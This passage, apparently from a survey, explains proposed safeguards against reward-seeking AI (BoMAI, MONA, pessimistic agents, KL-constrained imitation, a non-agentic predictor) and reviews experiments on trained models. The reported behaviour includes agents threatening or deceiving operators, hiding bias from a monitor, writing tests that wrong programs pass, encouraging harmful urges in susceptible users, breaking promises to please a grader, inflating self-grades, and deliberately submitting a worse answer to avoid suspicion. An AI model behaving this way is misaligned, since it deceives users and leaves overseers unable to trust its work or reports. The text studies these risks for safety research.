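$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big[\text{from some episode on, the most probable model is always benign}\big]=1.$$

The proof combines two results with an assumption. The most probable model eventually becomes as accurate as one likes about what the agent actually experiences. With a strong enough penalty, it also eventually uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate model, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that is *not* benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate one, so a model that meets the first two conditions must be benign.

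The intuition is that simulating the room and the world outside takes more memory than simulating the room alone. To look for evidence of this, they used a public leaderboard for OpenAI's Gym, a collection of small control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents with above-median scores and compared its width with the number of variables in the task. The width was 8 for a pendulum with 3 variables and 400 for a two-legged walker with 24.

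This evidence is weak, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim that it is conclusive. The same walker on rougher ground also has 24 variables, but its network had a width of 1,600, so a task's difficulty may matter as much as its size. The networks choose actions and need not predict the world. The assumption also concerns a small world inside a larger one, and Cohen and colleagues found no existing data on that comparison.

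A strong memory penalty makes the agent more likely to become harmless, but also slower to become competent. At $\beta=0.01$, each extra memory cell adds about 6.6 bits to a model's penalty. If an accurate model of the room needs a million more cells than a crude one, the agent will favor the crude model until that model's predictions have been worse by a total of 6.6 million bits.

### What the operator still faces

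The theorem does not specify the episode from which the agent is harmless. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the earlier episodes are not a worry. The agent should soon learn that an open door means no more reward, which they think would be easy to teach it during the episodes in which the mentor chooses the actions. They expect it to learn this long before it understands the outside world, which it never sees, well enough to plan anything elaborate there. This is plausible, but the agent may learn about the world faster than they suppose if the operator gives it an encyclopedia in the first week.

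Nothing in the design stops the agent from deceiving the operator. It earns reward for convincing her, so its answer is correct only to the extent that she can recognize a correct one. Cohen and colleagues do not count this as a dangerous failure, because people can find the mistake and try again. In a later episode, people could ask for the best argument that the next proposal will fail, and so become better judges. Cohen and colleagues also suggest a variant in which two agents argue opposite answers in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens too soon. In another variant, she states how likely she thinks some event is instead of giving reward, and the agent chooses what to tell her so that her estimate scores well against its own forecast. They note that outside a box, such an agent would have a reason to replace her with a better forecaster.

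"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" takes the risk of blackmail seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets full reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat afterward. The paper replies that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can make the threat empty by doing nothing when she leaves, and that a threat of worldwide catastrophe is unlikely to be the most credible one available. The first reply is strong against an open threat because BoMAI can only communicate, unlike the robot with the vinyl records, which had them in its hands. But it would be hard for the operator to do nothing after she goes home, and the arrangement is useful only if people act on what the agent tells them. If the agent has influenced her to do something later without realizing its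 purpose, she may not know what to refrain from.

The design also discourages long projects, because an episode can last only as long as a person will stay in a sealed room. If an experiment would take a month and help only in later episodes, the agent has no reason to suggest it unless the operator rewards the suggestion itself because she can see that it will be useful.

### Letting a person supply the foresight

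Farquhar and colleagues make such rewards the basis of a training method, MONA, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In state $s_i$, the agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big[\,r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\,\big].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can take part in long projects, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee. The method targets tampering and other multi-step tricks, in which an early step brings no benefit unless a later one exploits it.

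In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. The first model already solved such problems too well to show any improvement, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it had learned to write tests that a wrong program could pass. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Training with MONA used the same rewards at each step but did not credit the tests with the program's later success. The model trained this way earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

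The loan experiment has a ceiling that makes cheating easy to detect. The applicant's cash flow indicates the right decision in 70% of cases, and a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Without using nationality, an agent can therefore average at most

$$0.7\cdot 1+0.3\cdot(-1)=0.4.$$

When the same model wrote the summary and made the decision, MONA brought it to about 0.4. Ordinary training took it above the ceiling, although a monitor for mentions of nationality almost never found any. The summary of one Welsh applicant's finances praised a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the summary for an English applicant with identical figures stressed how little disposable income was left. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agent's reward but barely changed the MONA agent's. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty so that it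 rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries.

The MONA experiments varied how far ahead the agent planned on the grid where it can block a camera and collect its reward twice. With good approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed a single box into the hole, as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When noise was added to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all. In another test, an agent that always cheated at the start stopped cheating after training with MONA.

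How capable the agent can become depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It improves on her one optimization step at a time. But top players took Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, for a blunder until they saw how the game went. No overseer would have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

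MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that just lists the expected answer to each test. An agent could also threaten the overseer in one message and be rewarded at once if the overseer approves out of fear. The designer has to make the steps short enough that no single step can do unacceptable harm, and a very capable agent may need very short steps.

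### Avoiding what has never happened

An agent can look far ahead and still be cautious if it assumes the worst about anything new. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that lists its models of the world from the most probable down until they cover a fraction $b$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them:

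$$\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^{b}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Suppose such an agent assigns 99% probability to a world in which threatening the reward-giver brings a reward of 1 at every step, and 1% to a world in which a threat brings 0 forever. Honest work brings 0.6 per step in both. A maximizer of expected reward with these beliefs would value the threat at 0.99 per step and make it. If $b$ is 99.5%, the pessimistic agent's list includes the second world, so it values the threat at 0 and works honestly.

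The designer does not have to put that second world on the list. For any event $E$ that is simple enough to compute, the agent's hypotheses include a copy of the true world $\mu$ that behaves identically until $E$ first happens and gives no reward afterward. No experience can refute this copy while $E$ has not happened. With $w(\mu)$ as the prior weight of the true world and $c_E$ as the weight of the copy relative to it, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time with probability at least

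$$1-\frac{1-b}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

This covers disasters that nobody has thought of or could recognize at the time.

The guarantee is useful only if the agent is extremely pessimistic. Suppose a long demonstration first makes the agent nearly certain of the true world, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, so that $w(\mu)$ is close to 1. If the event takes 20 extra bits to describe, $c_E$ is about one in a million. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent can then ignore only about one part in a hundred million of its belief.

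Such an agent would do very little on its own, so it has a mentor. It asks her to act when she might do clearly better than its own worst-case estimate, or when every plan could lead to zero reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as she would and that the probability of asking her goes to zero, but they have no bound on how long this takes. The agent can also outdo her. For example, if she tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2, the agent will choose the better one more than half the time.

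The theorem applies to welcome events as much as to disasters, so a very pessimistic agent would not be the first to try a new treatment for a disease. It also protects only against events that have not happened before. If the mentor has once flattered the reward-giver into a higher reward, the theorem does not rule out the agent flattering her every day.

### Staying close to an imitation

Imitation ties the agent to human conduct more directly. A program learns from records of what a person did and predicts what she would do next, and the agent does that. A perfect imitator would take hostages only as often as she does, but it would also be no better than her at anything. Developers of language models therefore commonly start from an imitator and train it further for reward, with a penalty for moving too far away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

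$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\xi(a)},$$

where $a$ stands for a whole sequence of actions, $\pi$ for the agent and $\xi$ for the imitator. If the agent always makes a threat to which the imitator gives a probability of 1/1000, the distance is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 units called nats. If the imitator rules the threat out entirely, the distance is infinite.

A careful imitator rules out very little, though. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a universal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and favors simple ones, as AIXI does about the world. For every program that describes her, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event $E$ first happens and from then on maximizes reward. Her record up to that point can't distinguish them. The imitator must therefore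 always give some probability to her becoming a reward maximizer after $E$. Much the same construction kept the pessimistic agent safe, but here the agent can exploit it. Cohen and colleagues prove that after $E$ some policy earns nearly the maximum at a distance, in bits, of no more than about

$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d.$$

The first two terms are the lengths of the shortest programs for the utility function and for the event. The third is the length of the shortest program for the product of the reward level $v$ and the probability that the imitator assigned to the history, and $d$ is a small constant.

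The agent incurs most of this divergence only once, because after a few steps of reward-maximizing behavior the imitator assigns a high probability to more of it, and further steps add almost nothing. If the terms add up to 30 bits, the divergence is about 21 nats. A designer who allows the agent a hundredth of a nat per action has allowed it 100 nats over ten thousand actions, which is more than enough for it to wait until something new happens and then switch to reward-maximizing behavior.

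More demonstrations hardly help. They leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the dangers of self-driving, where unrecorded road conditions keep turning up despite enormous datasets. Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because the agent would then increase the probability only of actions that maximize reward, even if the imitation is perfect.

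They looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, with Mixtral playing the student and also serving as the imitator. The agent could move 10 or 20 nats away from Mixtral over a whole conversation. With 20 nats it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, at 0.5, and short turns left room for more of them. The agent spent most of its allowance on the first few silences, after which Mixtral expected silence. GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts:

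| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against plain Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against plain Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

An allowance of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the imitator does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a shy student with repeated silence. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt a simple habit using little of its allowance, even if people don't have that habit. It doesn't test whether seizing the reward would also use little of the allowance, since silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best way to earn reward.

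Their remedy is an imitator that is pessimistic about the person. It keeps a set of the most probable models of her and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. Suppose one model predicts that she always translates, and another predicts that she translates nine times out of ten and threatens someone the tenth time. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0.9 to translating and 0 to threatening. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that it asks her what to do. If the true model is in the set, an agent that stays within a given KL distance of this imitator is at least as close to the person, so it never does anything she would never do.

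The agent may have to stop and ask often. The known guarantee is that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, which still allows about 6,600 questions in the first million steps. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues also accept that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit a superhuman agent's performance, which they hope will be "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

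### A predictor without goals

All these agents still act for reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system that only explains and predicts. One part of their Scientist AI generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that show how uncertain the answers are. It receives no reward, so it has no reward-giver to pressure. It also doesn't imitate people, but tries to explain what they do. For example, it could consider fear as one possible explanation for why the owner of the vinyl records pressed 1.

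A system that only makes predictions can still be harmful. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box to make its percepts easy to predict. That agent chose actions to make its later predictions correct, whereas training a Scientist AI should only fit its answers to existing data. Some answers also influence what they describe. A widely read forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure, while a reassuring forecast might also have come true. The user can avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer.

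A system of this kind could suggest a translation or an experiment, but it would not run a household or complete a project. People would have to do that themselves, at their own speed, or use an agent. If they use an agent, Bengio and colleagues suggest adding the predictor as a guardrail that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. A reward maximizer with this guardrail would still gain from any threat that the predictor wrongly rated as harmless. Anyone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would bring the most reward and carrying out the answer.

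## Whether trained systems behave as the theory predicts

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but a trained neural network may not pursue it. Developers let the network act, score what it does, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The theorems about reward maximizers apply to the network only if these adjustments happen to make it pursue reward.

### What a reward does during training

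Alex Turner argued in 2022 that they generally won't. In policy-gradient training, a common method, a system with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and the training program then changes the parameters according to the reward $r$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of the action and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A high reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, but the system does not need to represent $r$. AIXI, by contrast, adds up future rewards whenever it compares plans. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

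Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at the time, so the reward strengthens habits related to trash and cans. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but the robot has no reason to want that, because thoughts about the button have never led to a reward. If the robot cares about clearing up trash, it may even have a reason not to press the button, because it can predict that it would keep pressing it and stop clearing up trash.

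Turner argues that when training selects systems that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

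This resembles Cohen and colleagues' argument that several hypotheses fit a record of rewards equally well. But Turner's robot has no hypotheses about reward, only habits that training has strengthened.

Turner accepts that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", unless its reward is more or less constant, but he doesn't think that real training leads to anything like AIXI. In a note he added in 2023, he limits the post to policy-gradient methods in which the system learns how to act without learning a model of the world. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, cites a counterargument by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each state is, and a large reward anywhere in the world raises the values of the states that lead to it until the agent sets out to collect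 it. Turner replies that this is guaranteed only if the agent explores very thoroughly, and that a real agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

He has since become less confident on one point, because language models are trained on text about reward before this training starts and may already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen.

Even if Turner is right, the person holding the button may not be safe. His colleague Quintin Pope says the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, so that no one could use it to change the robot's values.

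### Whether a planner can succeed without trying

Cohen's main reply is that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks must treat some observation as evidence of its goal, and can then interfere with that observation. On the podcast Hear This Idea, he gives the example of a chatbot that treats the words "perfect, that's great" as a sign of success and could find a way to get that response without doing good work.

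He also finds it hard to believe that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. For the chess program, he thinks that believing reward comes from winning and just wanting to win are two descriptions of the same thing, so that part of the dispute is about words.

Cohen replies that evolution is a slow optimizer that selects only on lives people have actually lived, and it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, identify the policies that do badly there and correct them in advance. He therefore expects better algorithms to weed out policies that pass up reward. This is a good argument for methods that train on simulated futures, but the update rule above strengthens only what the system has actually done, so it does not directly reinforce tampering in a system that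 has never tampered.

### Lies that nobody notices

Steven Byrnes reaches a conclusion close to Cohen's by a different argument. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's outward behavior and the state of the world. He writes that nearly all the reward functions in the research literature are of this kind. Such a function can punish a lie only when there are outward signs of it.

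Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6, and a lie earns 1 if the person giving the reward believes it and 0 if she catches it. Three-quarters of the agent's lies are clumsy, and she catches 90% of these. The rest are subtle, and she catches 10%. Overall she catches 70% of lies, so lying earns 0.3 on average, less than honesty. But subtle lies earn 0.9 on average, so an agent that can tell the two kinds apart learns to give up clumsy lies and tell subtle ones more often.

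Byrnes expects such an agent to come to see undetected rule-breaking as good, and to cooperate only until it finds a chance to escape or take over. He mainly has in mind a future AI that works somewhat like the human brain. It would plan with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. Further training would bring this estimate closer to the actual reward, including any mistakes in that reward. If the reward depends on human feedback, the agent could discover that kidnapping people's families gets good feedback.

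In this picture, as Turner says, an agent can want something other than its reward. A person who has never tried an addictive drug may avoid it for life, although the drug would activate the brain's reward system. But training tends to bring the agent's wants into line with its reward. Stopping the training early would prevent this, but wouldn't ensure that the agent's wants at that point are the right ones. Byrnes would prefer a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking, as he believes human social instincts do, but he doesn't claim to know how to build one. He thinks his argument also applies to language models if reinforcement learning, rather than imitating text, becomes the main source of their competence.

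### An observation that would separate the views

An experiment can distinguish the two views only if it separates the task from the reward, because both predict the same behavior when finishing the task earns the reward. By Turner's definition, a reward optimizer reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward, so an experimenter can offer a system that choice. An experimenter can also change what a system believes about its grader, the person or program that scores it, and see whether its behavior changes accordingly.

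Many reports of misbehavior don't meet this standard. A system can exploit a flawed measure, influence a person, or take control of the process that produces its reward, and it may do one without being disposed to do the others.

Building a reward maximizer and watching it tamper doesn't show whether trained systems would do the same, either. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents small working variants of AIXI that run in a web browser. In one demonstration, an agent that plans six steps ahead explores a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also contains a tile that changes the agent so that everything it perceives is maximally rewarding. The agent searches normally until this second tile is within six steps, then heads straight for it and afterward stops exploring. Aslanides put the tile there and programmed the agent to maximize reward, so the demonstration only illustrates the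 theory. It also shows that a short planning range prevents tampering only while the agent is far from the tile.

### Cheating on tests

There is plenty of evidence that trained systems exploit flawed measures. For example, in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b to follow a list of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained these versions and the original model on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured the effect with tasks whose automatic tests contradict the instructions, so that a program can pass only by cheating.

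On one set of these tasks, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The versions with the rule also learned to cheat, even when they were still rewarded for following it, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. But on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, they still cheated less than the original model. A model whose goal was reward should have cheated there too, so the result looks more like Turner's strengthened habits, though it gives no evidence about how the model would treat a person.

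### Users who can be flattered

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked at influence on people, though language models played all the people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from these simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

| The user | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
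|---|---|---|
| Talks about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Wonders about trying something harmful | Persuading the user, who then enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
| Asks a political question | Agreement | To agree, however extreme the view |

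The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these conversations, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of the new training. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, so even a myopic agent, which does not plan for the long term, could have learned the same behavior.

In a further experiment on harmful urges, Williams and colleagues made only a small share of the users susceptible. Even at 2%, the model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else proper advice. It is easy to see why such a small minority is enough. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 0.4 and lowers anyone else's by 0.6. Encouraging everybody changes the average rating by

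$$0.02\cdot 0.4-0.98\cdot 0.6=-0.58,$$

while encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.008. The gain is tiny, but it costs nothing elsewhere, and a developer watching the average would hardly notice it.

Background information helped the model find these users by hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people may be harder to read. Williams and colleagues also chose ratings that favored bad behavior, and they call the setup in which users enjoy the harmful activity unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that feedback training can teach manipulation when manipulation earns good ratings, but not how often it would earn them from real users. Strengthened habits would explain everything the model did, so it need not have wanted good ratings to harm users.

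Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety evaluations. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, although the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation, much as Byrnes's argument would predict. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before.

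### Following what the grader is thought to want

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues came closer to an experiment that separates the views. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

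Simply telling a model what the grader likes doesn't work well, because it may suspect a test. One model took a stated grader preference for a trap and did the opposite. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. These described what various parties prefer but never showed an AI acting on it. The researchers made two copies of each model. In one, the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ while another party $D$, such as the users, prefers the opposite. In the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. If $R$ is how often a model's work has the feature, the measure is

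$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive result means that the model's output matches the grader's preference rather than the other party's. Giving the other party the opposite preference matters because a model given only the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

In the main test of honesty, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but cannot finish its task without it. The documents told one copy that the grader rewards finished tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and told the other copy the reverse. The models were an early and a late snapshot from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They broke the promise this often:

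| Snapshot | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it was given any documents, the late snapshot broke the promise about 87% of the time. Documents in which the leadership wanted honesty barely changed that rate, while documents in which the grader wanted honesty cut it to about 10%.

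Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the results of conflicts between other parties changed little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average shift toward the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so a narrow habit of cheating doesn't easily explain the difference.

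These results are hard to reconcile with the view that reward only strengthens task-related habits, because the late snapshot's beliefs about the grader guided its behavior. The results don't show whether it pursued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because the method doesn't distinguish between the two. The trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but it often failed for the model trained to please users.

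Turner has since said he would be proved wrong if ordinary training produced a system that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task and tries to influence the reward signal itself. The late snapshot doesn't meet the second condition, because it did what it thought the grader would like and did not interfere with the grader. Snapshots from the same run did look for the grading program and read it in up to a third of samples on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, but reading the program doesn't alter it.

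### Handing over the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarize news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and the grade became its reward. Tampering with the grade then raises reward immediately, so it is worthwhile for a reward maximizer at any discount factor. In a second condition, the model graded itself but an external check determined the reward. In a third, the reward was external and the model did not grade itself. When its own grades counted, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the third condition, both were about 0.20.

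Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the accuracy. When grades determined the reward, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. When they didn't, it was about 0.55 for summaries and near or below zero for the other two tasks. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to ordinary overconfidence, but some of it may come from how summaries were scored. The external score measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference text, so a good summary can score low. The scoring was the same in both conditions, so it doesn't explain the additional 0.37 when grades determined the reward. Inflating grades didn't always replace doing the work, since Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right.

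Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the grade inflation, which supports keeping the two separate as a simple precaution. But these models didn't have to discover the reward channel or take control of it. Every high grade immediately brought a high reward, so policy-gradient training would reinforce high grading even in a system with no concept of reward.

There is less evidence of systems taking control that nobody gave them. In 2024, Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for his view. Models have become far more capable since then, and Højmark and colleagues cite a more recent case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for its task, then deliberately submitted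 a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model didn't interfere with the reward process, but it did take into account that a person might review its work.
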